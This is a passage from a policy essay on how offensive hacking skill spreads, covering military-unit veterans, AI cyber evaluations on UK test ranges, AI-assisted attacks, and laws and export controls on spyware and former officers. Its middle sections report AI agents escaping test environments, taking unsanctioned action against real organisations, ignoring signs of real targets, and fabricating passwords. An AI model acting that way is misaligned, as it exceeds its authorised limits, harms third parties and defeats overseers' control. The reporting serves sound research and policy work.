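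Six companies are too few to estimate a percentage. Even in a random sample, three out of six would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. This sample isn't random, because it consists of companies that reporters wrote about, usually on the day the company announced an investment. A founder's time in a secret unit makes a good story, but so does its absence, as Torati's headline shows. Including a seventh company, Cathedral, founded by former staff of the Trump administration's DOGE office, could move the share either way.

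A proper count would start with a list of every company that sells this kind of software, including those that failed, drawn up by someone who had not yet looked at the founders. A hundred companies would be enough to estimate the share to within about ten percentage points. The researcher would then need to find out what each founder and early engineer did in the service and how long ago, since someone who translated intercepted phone calls in 2005 should not count the same as someone who wrote exploits last year. These careers would be hardest to check, because armies keep much of this work secret and founders have reasons to exaggerate it. Like the older Israeli figures, the share would need a comparison group, such as other software companies founded in the same country in the same years.

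## Does AI let people without the training do the work?

In late 2025 AI mostly did not let untrained people do offensive cyber work, but by the spring of 2026 it did for many practice tasks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, asked 157 people to break into practice systems and gave half of them leading AI chatbots. Nearly everybody failed the harder attacks, with or without a chatbot. A few months later Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same tasks to an AI agent, using plain instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. The agent solved each task in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

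The claim that AI spreads offensive skill can mean that it makes experts faster or that it makes novices capable, and the difference matters for policy. Experts who work faster with AI still learned the trade somewhere, often in a military unit, so limits on departing soldiers would still cover many of them. Those limits might not affect novices who use a good enough AI agent, since they may have had no contact with veterans.

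### Experts and novices

RAND, an American research institute, ran the trial from September 2025 to January 2026 for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On the easiest attack, novices with a chatbot succeeded 18 percentage points more often than novices without one, while people with a technical background gained 5 points. Novices who finished a task were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and the technical group was 1.4 times as fast.

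These differences were generally too small to rule out chance. But if each of the four groups had about 40 people, the trial would often miss a real gain of 18 points, so it doesn't show that chatbots were useless. The chatbots helped novices most with the opening questions of each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues describe as "onboarding". Half of the people with a chatbot found that it sometimes refused to answer.

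A hacking competition produced the opposite pattern. Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges over three days. According to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a good deal from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. However, teams chose whether to register as AI or human-only, so the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to AI. The company also benefits from the finding that beginners still need training.

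Both studies tested people working with AI. In RAND's later exercise, the agent, Claude Code, did nearly everything, and the person mainly dealt with programs that had stopped responding. No novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues inferred that novices could do the same because their own instructions contained so little. The inference seems sound for anyone able to install Claude Code. The cost figure may be slightly too low, because one model used progress that another had left on the target system.

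### The British test ranges

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover from its mistakes. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and imitates a small, weakly defended company, with a vulnerable route that its designers planted. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

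AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and nobody planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in all 23 runs they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

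Some press reports contrasted those five hours with the five months that people spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that this does not show how long human attackers would need to break through it. AISI makes a better comparison by recording how long human experts take over various tasks, then estimating the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reached 16 minutes when AISI limited how much text it could process.

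In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had changed the estimate to 4.7 months, which would multiply the length by about six in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The Zero Energy result has important limits. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make OpenAI's public models refuse many hacking requests. The network had automatic defences but no staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can get in from outside. AISI regards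 it as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

### AI in the five parts of a capability

AI has advanced furthest in finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can write working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. It gave both Astra models this rating. AISI's result supports the rating under the second criterion but is weaker evidence under the first, because the test used a single simulated network rather than many real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on exercises in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

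The developers of the Firefox browser publish some security fixes before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that people can download, and it produced working exploits for six releases of the browser at about $1,000 each. This is similar to the work of the researcher in the imaginary phone operation, but easier, because a published fix shows where the flaw is. Until the update arrives, though, such an exploit works on every user, so for a short time it is nearly as good as a zero-day.

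Writing malicious software has also become much easier. Unskilled attackers used to depend on other people's programs, but Sperisen and colleagues found that an agent can now write and run them on request. On Zero Energy, both Astra models built their own tools and repaired ones that failed. Writing software that defenders don't notice is harder. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, so the newer model had hardly improved, though it did better at nearly everything else reported. A tool that gets caught half the time could still suit a criminal with thousands of victims, but it would be much less useful to an intelligence agency watching one ministry.

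There is little evidence about how well AI handles command and control. AISI kept the Zero Energy range off the internet, so the models never had to run servers outside the network or keep them hidden. Attackers can already rent most of what they need for command and control, which leaves less for AI to add. Keeping such servers running for months while investigators try to trace them is harder, and these tests did not include it.

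Operational management is partly automated. The Astra models chose their own route through Zero Energy, formed theories about how the network worked and tested them, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Models seem less reliable at deciding which network to attack and when to stop. After its models broke into real organisations during Irregular's tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. A human operator who made that mistake for an intelligence agency could cause a diplomatic crisis.

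AISI had a similar incident. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it. It paused its riskiest tests until it had restricted that access and begun monitoring the agents in real time, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These incidents are good evidence that models can break into real systems but can't yet be trusted to stay within an operation's limits.

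Training and support, the last of the five, may change the most for buyers. A police force that buys spyware needs the vendor's trainers and someone to call when the software fails. A chatbot can answer many of the force's questions at any hour, as the "onboarding" effect in the RAND trial suggests. An agent that does the whole job reduces the need to learn, but its user depends on the model and might not notice a bad result or know how to continue if the model failed.

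### How a model acquires practised skill

Weapons designers could not write down their judgement, and experienced hackers probably can't write down all of theirs. A language model can acquire some of that skill without anyone putting it into words. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection that includes program code and published accounts of old software flaws. To predict well, the model has to learn regularities in how programs work and fail. The developers then train it on worked examples of people solving problems step by step.

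The next stage is practice with feedback, which is the closest to what happens in a military unit. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely. Exploits suit this method well because a computer can often check whether one worked, and thousands of attempts can run at once. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, says the model has the same base as its predecessor and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stages after the initial text prediction. If this is right, a company can add considerable offensive skill to an existing model without repeating that initial stage.

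The resulting skill is still tacit in one sense, because the developers can't read it out of the parameters as a set of rules. But they can copy the parameters exactly, while nobody can copy an experienced hacker's skill that way. A skill stored in files that thousands of people have downloaded is also much harder to lose than the weapons designers' craft, which might disappear when they retire.

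Physical skills may be different. A 2025 trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. Newer models might give better advice, but the novice still has to handle the equipment. Hacking happens almost entirely on a computer, where an agent can do the work directly.

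Some hacking skills also lack good feedback. According to AISI, its ranges in July 2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a noisy attack scored as well as a quiet one. If companies train models in similar environments, this might explain why models lag at evading detection, although companies publish little about their training. It would also mean the weakness is temporary, because a developer could build a range with defenders and reward the model for evading detection. Sperisen and colleagues recommend testing models against active defenders, which would cost more and make results depend on how good the defenders are.

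I would expect judgement about targets to take longer.

AI models can already translate stolen messages, so they can do some of the work of the linguists Smeets lists among the people a cyber command needs. Someone must still decide whom to spy on and answer for it when an operation goes wrong. An agency may not know for years whether breaking into a ministry was worth the risk, and it has few past cases to learn from.

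### Attacks in the real world

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions in each campaign. Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work. The attackers were probably trained staff who used AI to attack more targets with fewer people, so the case provides little evidence about novices.

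Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes two later events. In July 2026 an AI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an attack on Taiwan's government, which is probably the same attack. Booz Allen concludes that the United States must speed up its own use of AI in attack and defence. It would benefit from this, because it sells cyber services to the American government.

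The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had collected 289 reported attacks involving AI by 17 November 2026.

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | Attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

In 197 of the 289 cases AI only assisted a person, and in 25 it ran the attack on its own. The rise is partly due to more reporting, since companies now look for AI use and journalists write about it. Only 57 of the cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. The published counts also don't show how skilled the attackers were, so we can't use them to tell whether novices had joined in.

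Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Three months is a short time, and a poll would miss espionage against governments. But if AI agents had turned large numbers of novices into successful criminals, some increase would probably have appeared.

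Israel's National Cyber Directorate gave technology executives a more alarming account on 10 September, reported in Ynet's *27 Seconds to a Full Break-in* (Kahan, 2026). It said that in recent test scenarios, attackers needed about 27 seconds to spread through an organisation's network after first getting in, and advanced models could complete 28 of the 32 steps of a complex attack alone. The directorate may have been quoting an older British result, because AISI's range The Last Ones also has 32 steps and Claude Mythos Preview had finished all of them in April. The directorate announced a national unit to respond to large attacks and a laboratory for AI, cloud and quantum computing. The directorate's head, Yossi Karadi, argued that human defenders are too slow against attacks that move at machine speed.

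### How long does a lead last?

Whoever has the best model has an advantage only until others catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to measure how long that takes for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It combines results from cybersecurity tests into one score, the cyber version of its Epoch Capabilities Index, and checks when the best closed models reached the best open-weight model's current score. It estimates a lag of 6-7 months (Lee and Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 16 October 2026).

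The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed models had already reached 171, but warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The ranking can be very different on a single test. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws.

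The six-to-seven-month gap is measured from the spring releases to October, when Epoch published. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so the closed models' lead was only four or five months then, though Z.ai first offered the model to selected security partners. The measured gap grows each month until someone releases a better open model. AISI, using its own tests, put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps.

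OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If a lag of six or seven months held, anyone could download a model of similar cyber ability by about June 2027. Its users could remove whatever safeguards it came with, and a predecessor, GLM-5.2, had few to remove. In an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI it refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A state that keeps its best model secret would thus hold that particular lead for months, while an experienced team's ability to stay hidden may last a good deal longer. (Which limits on access to models are worth having despite this is a separate question.)

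### The same systems in defence

Defenders can use these models to look for flaws in their own software, whose code they can usually see. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed that June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the model appeared. Most of these flaws had presumably existed for some time, and disclosure ended attackers' chance to use them secretly. AISI ran several models against a test copy of its own research platform and found and fixed several real problems in two weeks.

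Each published fix also helps attackers, as the Firefox experiment showed, and AI has made it quicker to turn a fix into an exploit. Disclosure therefore protects only those who update at once and puts everyone else at greater risk. Fixes for industrial equipment were slow even before AI, and a hospital or water company may be unable to shut down its equipment every time one arrives. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to attacks. He regards the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs.

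Safeguards can also hinder defenders, since a request to find a flaw is the same whoever makes it. The leading models often refused many defenders' requests in 2026, and in August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Hugging Face responded to the July intrusion using GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that had not refused any requests.

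## Can the law stop former officers from selling what they know?

The law can stop some of these sales. A former officer who hands over secret documents commits a crime in nearly every country, and a few countries now also restrict which jobs former officers may take. Skill is harder to control because officers can't be made to give it up when they leave. AI models still do badly at avoiding detection, so a person who can keep an operation hidden for months remains worth hiring.

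### What counts as a secret

Suppose the researcher from the imaginary phone operation leaves her agency, and a foreign ministry offers her a job. If she is American, she has signed a non-disclosure agreement, because nobody may see classified information without one. The agreement lasts for life, so even in twenty years she may not tell the ministry which flaws her agency used or whose networks it entered. The U.S. Department of Justice (2018) explained the signing requirement when it charged Jerry Lee, a former CIA officer, with conspiring to pass defence information to China. A judge later sentenced Lee to 19 years in prison.

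The agreement doesn't stop her from finding a new flaw for the ministry. Suppose she starts with the code that handles pictures because her old team found three flaws, all secret, in similar code. Any experienced researcher might have the same hunch that picture code is a good place to look, and published accounts of old flaws support it. She may not know where her own hunch came from. A prosecutor would have to prove its source to a jury, and would prefer to do so without describing the secret flaws in open court.

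Courts have long dealt with a milder version of this problem when employees move between companies. Courts generally forbid employees to take trade secrets but let them use their general skills, partly because people have to earn a living.

### The pilots

Export law avoids the problem by treating teaching as an export. Under American arms rules, anyone who trains a foreign military needs a licence from the State Department, even if the lessons include no secrets. Prosecutors relied on these rules in the Project Raven settlement and have also used them against pilots.

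The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Air Force Pilot Arrested for Providing Defense Services* (2026) describes Gerald Brown, who left active duty as a major in 1996 and later taught American pilots on F-35 simulators for defence contractors. According to prosecutors, he arranged in 2023 to train Chinese air force pilots. An intermediary negotiated his contract with Su Bin, a Chinese national who had pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to hack American defence contractors. Brown flew to China that December and spent three hours of his first day answering questions about the US Air Force. He stayed until February 2026, and the authorities arrested him in Indiana later that month. The charges remain allegations.

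A ban that expired a few years after service would not have covered Brown, who had left the Air Force 27 years before he went to China. The licence requirement did cover him because it has no time limit. But if the complaint is right, he taught for two years before his arrest. The case against Daniel Duggan, a former Marine Corps pilot, has moved even more slowly. Prosecutors charged him in 2017 with teaching Chinese pilots to take off from and land on aircraft carriers. Australia arrested him in 2022, and his extradition was still pending in February 2026.

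China has recruited pilots in several Western countries. Europe Sun's *Western traitors help boost PLA pilot training*, which repeats a Daily Mail investigation, reports that at least 18 British pilots were involved, with pay packages of $330,000. It says British intelligence agencies watched some of them for a long time but had no law to use against them, a gap that Parliament closed with the National Security Act 2023. Much of the recruitment reportedly went through the Test Flying Academy of South Africa, a flight school that the United States sanctioned in 2023. The school says it has always obeyed the law and never deliberately sought out serving NATO personnel.

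Pilots are easier to monitor than hackers because a flying instructor has to turn up at an airfield, while a hacker can teach as many students over an encrypted call. It is also harder to tell when hacking lessons count as military training, because a foreign ministry and a bank might buy the same course.

### The American rule after Project Raven

For several years, American intelligence staff with access to the most sensitive information only had to report jobs with foreign governments, for up to two years after leaving, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. Congress replaced this requirement with a ban in March 2022, six months after the Raven settlement, and strengthened the ban that December. The current rule is section 3073a of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, which Congress last amended in December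 2024. That version still seems to be in force, since the intelligence part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) has no section on post-service jobs.

The rule covers people who held a "covered intelligence position", a post that the head of an intelligence agency has designated because it gives access to sensitive sources or methods, or to other exceptionally sensitive matters. It applies to an agency's own staff and to contractors and soldiers assigned there. Cyber Command is not one of the intelligence agencies, so a military hacker who served only there might not be covered.

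For 30 months after leaving such a post, a person may not work for or advise a foreign government, or a company that a foreign government controls or largely finances, on national security, intelligence, military matters or internal security. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria, but only for people who still held a covered post after the agencies issued new regulations under the December 2022 law.

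Former staff must report any job of this kind to their old agency when they accept it and at least once a year afterwards. The rule sets no end date for this duty, so it seems to last for life. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully breaks the ban or fails to report faces a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The agency must also revoke the security clearance of a former employee who deliberately fails to report or files a false report.

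An agency head can waive either ban for up to five years at a time, after finding that the job would not harm national security. Time worked under a waiver does not count toward the 30-month ban. In guidance from March 2023, officials said that some foreign work by former staff may advance American interests, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*. The Director of National Intelligence decided on waivers until December 2024. Each agency now decides for itself, so the people judging an application know the old job well but may also know the applicant.

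No prosecution under the rule seems to have become public. That could mean people obey it, or that violators haven't been caught. The Director must tell Congress every year how many former staff hold such jobs, for which employers and which governments, but the rule does not require anyone to publish the figures.

Lori Stroud and David Evenden both went to Abu Dhabi to work on Project Raven soon after leaving the NSA. If the rule had existed then and the agency had designated their posts, both would have needed a waiver. Without one, Evenden would have had to wait until about early 2017, a year after he came home. But the State Department had already licensed the project, so the agency might well have granted the waivers. The serious abuses came later, when the targets changed, and revoking a waiver takes 60 days' notice. Once they had been out of the NSA for 30 months, the rule would have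 allowed the job without a waiver, because the Emirates are not among the six countries.

Private buyers are a bigger gap in the rule. It does not cover a foreign spyware vendor that no government controls, unless "financed" includes a company that depends on government contracts, which is unclear from the text.

The reporting duty also depends on people knowing whom they work for. In June 2026 American authorities seized the websites of supposed consulting companies that offered paid research work to people with national security expertise, and prosecutors linked the companies' operation to China (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds*). A retired official who wrote a paper for such a company might be working for the Chinese government without realising it. She would not know she had anything to report, and would not have knowingly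 broken the ban.

### Australia's permits

Australia passed the Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act in April 2024, after the reports about pilots. Under the Act, former members of the armed forces, the defence department and the submarine agency need a permit to work for a foreign military or government body, including a state-owned company. Work for Australia's Five Eyes partners needs no permit. The Act has no list of forbidden countries. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *SAMS consultation paper*, the department assesses the risk of each job, applying is free and a permit lasts at most three years.

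Former Australian defence staff who work without a required permit face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *SAMS factsheet* (2024). That is four times the maximum under the American post-service rule. Whether a person needs a permit depends partly on what they did in the department and how long ago they left.

The law also covers Australians who never served. Any citizen or permanent resident needs permission to train a foreign military in tactics or in the use of goods on the military part of Australia's export control list, according to Piper Alderman's *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets Act*.

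According to Ai Group, an Australian employers' association, the law applies whether or not the work involves secrets. Prosecutors therefore don't have to separate secrets from skill, but they can end up charging people who did the government little harm. The first charge came in April 2026, against a 25-year-old army reservist. The Australian Federal Police's *SA Army reservist charged with breaching Defence legislation* (2026) alleges that he served for several months as a drone operator in the Ukrainian armed forces without permission. A critic of the arrest, quoted in AAP's *Army reservist charged with fighting in Ukraine*, pointed out that Australia trains Ukrainian troops and invites people who have fought there to talk to its soldiers about drone tactics. Although the government can answer that the man could have applied for a permit, the case is an odd first use of a law meant to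 keep military knowledge from China.

The law may also miss many of the people who know most about hacking. Former contractors do not count as former defence staff, as Ai Group notes, whereas the American rule includes them. The Australian Signals Directorate, which became a separate agency in 2018, is not on the department's list of those who must apply. Its former staff must still keep its secrets, but a hacker who has worked only there, and only since 2018, may not need a permit for a foreign job unless the job includes training soldiers.

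### Israel's law on know-how

Global Anticorruption Blog's *How Regulatory Gaps in National Security Create Corruption* argues that the Israeli government does not regulate what former Unit 8200 soldiers do with their skills. Israel does seem to have no equivalent of the American ban for ordinary veterans of the unit. But the blog's opening argument leaves out the Defence Export Control Law of 2007, which requires everybody to get a licence from the defence ministry to export defence equipment, services or know-how. Know-how includes technical information and instruction, which a person can export by talking.

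Under this law, an Israeli who sends the design of a spyware product to a customer in Cyprus needs a licence, and so does one who flies to Abu Dhabi to train a customer's staff. The law is harder to apply to an Israeli who takes a salaried job at a foreign company. If she brings no documents and writes only new code, the ministry could apply the law only by treating her ordinary work as a transfer of Israeli know-how. By the same reasoning, many Israeli security engineers in California might need licences.

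The best-known criminal cases have involved code or weapons rather than skill alone. In 2018 prosecutors charged an NSO employee with copying the company's code and trying to sell it for $50 million. In 2021 the security service Shin Bet announced an investigation of more than 20 Israelis suspected of developing and testing armed drones for an unnamed Asian country. By contrast, the Unit 8200 veterans who reportedly worked at DarkMatter seem to have faced no charges.

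### Paying people to stay

A government can also try to make the foreign job less attractive. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons stopped receiving regular pay. In 1992 the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, governments chose which to fund, and the centre paid the scientists directly. Tens of thousands took part. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

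Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber studied whether such payments worked. In a survey published in 2005, they asked 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists about working abroad, and about a fifth said they would consider a job in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. This is the best evidence that the approach helped, but it covers only what people said they might do. The grants were also not awarded at random, and a scientist with friends in Western laboratories may have been both more likely to win one and less interested in working in those four countries.

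American government auditors were more sceptical. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2001 that the State Department did not know how many senior weapons scientists there were or where they all worked, and could not reach those at some institutes under the Russian defence ministry. In 2007 it reviewed projects in a similar US Energy Department programme and found that more than half of the scientists paid had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some institutes used the money to attract young scientists, which might have helped keep weapons institutes going. These findings suggest that much of the money did not reach the scientists it was meant for. The grants may still have influenced those who did have dangerous knowledge, but nobody can know how many people would have gone to Iran without one.

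This approach would probably work less well for hackers. A modest grant could compete with a foreign offer in Russia in the 1990s because salaries there had collapsed. A similar grant could not have matched DarkMatter's pay. Former military hackers can already find well-paid lawful work at American contractors and Israeli start-ups, and Peter Williams sold exploits while earning a large salary at Trenchant. Payments might work better for self-taught researchers in poorer countries, who can find serious flaws but have few good jobs nearby. Larger rewards for reporting flaws to the manufacturer would help them in much the same way that the Moscow centre's grants were meant to help physicists.

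### Asking companies who works for them

Rules on former officials do little about later moves from one company to another, such as when NSO employees left to found QuaDream. The Atlantic Council's researchers have therefore suggested that export licensing bodies ask spyware vendors where their key staff used to work. In 2021, DeSombre and colleagues proposed related "know your vendor" laws, which would require companies to identify their suppliers and customers before selling to a government.

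The best argument for asking licence applicants about their staff is that companies can change their names more easily than people can. When a vendor such as Candiru changes its name again, an official who saw the same engineers on the new application would recognise the old business. A company that wants a licence also has more reason to answer than a retired officer in Abu Dhabi has to report a job.

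Suppose an Israeli vendor lists ten engineers, of whom six served in Unit 8200, three worked at NSO and one worked at DarkMatter. The ministry would learn very little from the first nine work histories, because most Israeli applicants will have similar staff. It might want to ask the tenth engineer what she built at DarkMatter and whether anyone licensed it. Past employment would thus be more useful for spotting unusual employers than for identifying military training.

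A dishonest company could leave the tenth engineer off the list, or pay her as a freelancer. Staff also change, so the ministry would need an updated list at least whenever a licence came up for renewal. The larger risk is that officials would begin to refuse licences because of past jobs that were lawful at the time. Skilled people who had held such jobs would then have a reason to move to a country whose officials don't ask about past employers.

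I would still favour asking the question, because it is easy to ask and would let officials follow people through several companies. Its value would depend on someone comparing the answers over time and on several countries sharing them.

### Would restrictions put off recruits?

Some people join an intelligence agency partly for the career that follows, so restricting that career can make recruitment harder. Congress allowed for this when it made the ban on work for the six countries permanent. According to the notes in PolicyRisk's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Officers and Employees*, staff had to be given between 30 and 60 days after receiving notice to opt out of a covered post and so avoid the permanent ban. There seem to be no public figures on how many did so, or public studies of whether recruitment suffered.

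The American rule probably deters very few people. Those who leave an agency can still work for American contractors, banks, technology companies and start-ups, and most want to work for employers like these. Australia's law might matter more to someone who hopes for a career abroad, because she would have to reapply every three years and could not be sure of approval.

Military service is compulsory for 18-year-olds in Israel, but competing for a place in Unit 8200 is voluntary, and many compete because of what its veterans have gone on to do. A narrow ban on working for foreign governments and spyware vendors would hardly affect these applicants, since most of the veterans' companies sell defensive products. A ban on any use of military skills would threaten the whole industry. Officials would also have to decide which of a founder's abilities came from the army, and even researchers who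 have studied the question cannot tell.

How much a ban protects also depends on its length. A soldier who left at 22 under a rule like the American one would be free to work for most foreign governments before turning 25. By then manufacturers would have fixed many of the flaws she knew about, so the delay would protect a good part of the unit's secrets, but she would still know how to find new flaws.

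## Do export controls and sanctions restrain the companies?

Export controls and sanctions have badly damaged a few well-known vendors, above all NSO Group, but governments still buy spyware and new companies still appear to sell it. A veteran who may legally work anywhere needs an employer that can sell what she makes, and governments have more ways to act against the employer than against her. They can require a licence for each export, cut the company off from suppliers and banks, refuse visas to its managers, or stop buying its products.

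### A rule that alarmed the wrong people

The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) that should need an export licence. The arrangement isn't legally binding, as Roberts and colleagues note, so members normally write the list into their own law. The European Union does this through a regulation that binds all its member states and lets them control further items on human rights grounds. Israel has not joined but follows the list.

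In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added entries on intrusion software to their control list. They defined it roughly as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also either takes data or makes a program carry out instructions from outside. Because that describes nearly every exploit, they left intrusion software itself off the list and instead listed the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, to catch vendors such as Hacking Team. They also listed the technology for developing intrusion software, which alarmed security researchers most.

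Suppose the researcher who found the flaw in the phone's picture handling lived in Germany and wanted the manufacturer, in California, to fix it. She would have had to explain the flaw and show that an attacker could use it, and her explanation would arguably have been technology for developing intrusion software. She might therefore have needed a licence to send it to the manufacturer, though not to publish it, because published information was exempt. Firms with researchers in several countries feared that they would need a licence for an email between colleagues.

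The US Commerce Department's draft rule of May 2015 made these fears worse. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused one for products with zero-day capabilities. The department received more than 200 comments, nearly all critical. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a Pwn2Own contest in Japan, where the controls already applied, because of the legal work involved.

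The department never put the draft into force, and American negotiators returned to seek better wording. In December 2017 the members agreed that the technology entry would not apply to people who report a vulnerability to those who can fix it, or who share information while responding to an attack. They also replaced "operation" and "communication" with the narrower "command and control". The final American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It exempts most sales to private customers in friendly countries, but still requires a licence for sales to government buyers in many countries, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates.

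How strict a licensing rule is in practice depends on the officials who apply it. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence covering dozens of countries in 2015, then revoked it in 2016 after the company's files leaked, although the law had not changed.

### Israel's shorter list of buyers

The 2007 law that covers know-how also requires Israeli vendors to get the defence ministry's permission to export. For years the ministry readily gave it. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a lawyer at Access Now who lists Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda among the governments to which Israel let NSO sell Pegasus.

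In November 2021 the newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel's defense ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell cyber products from 102 to 37. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Mexico and Morocco were among the countries removed. The next month the ministry began requiring buyers to declare that they would use the products only against terrorism and serious crime. The declaration is weak because the government that signs it also decides who counts as a terrorist.

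The shorter list is a much stronger measure, but it is hard to check because the ministry doesn't publish its licences. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that somebody used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. Outsiders can't tell whether, in this case, an old customer had kept its service, a new licence had replaced the old one, or a foreign agency was responsible.

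### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and people to whom nobody may export certain American products without a licence. In November 2021 the department added NSO and Candiru, the first spyware vendors on the list, and two suppliers of exploits, COSEINC and Positive Technologies. Officials would review licence applications with a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021), so an exporter would have to argue for an exception. A listed vendor may struggle to buy American servers, software and cloud services. The stigma probably matters more, since banks and customers also check the list.

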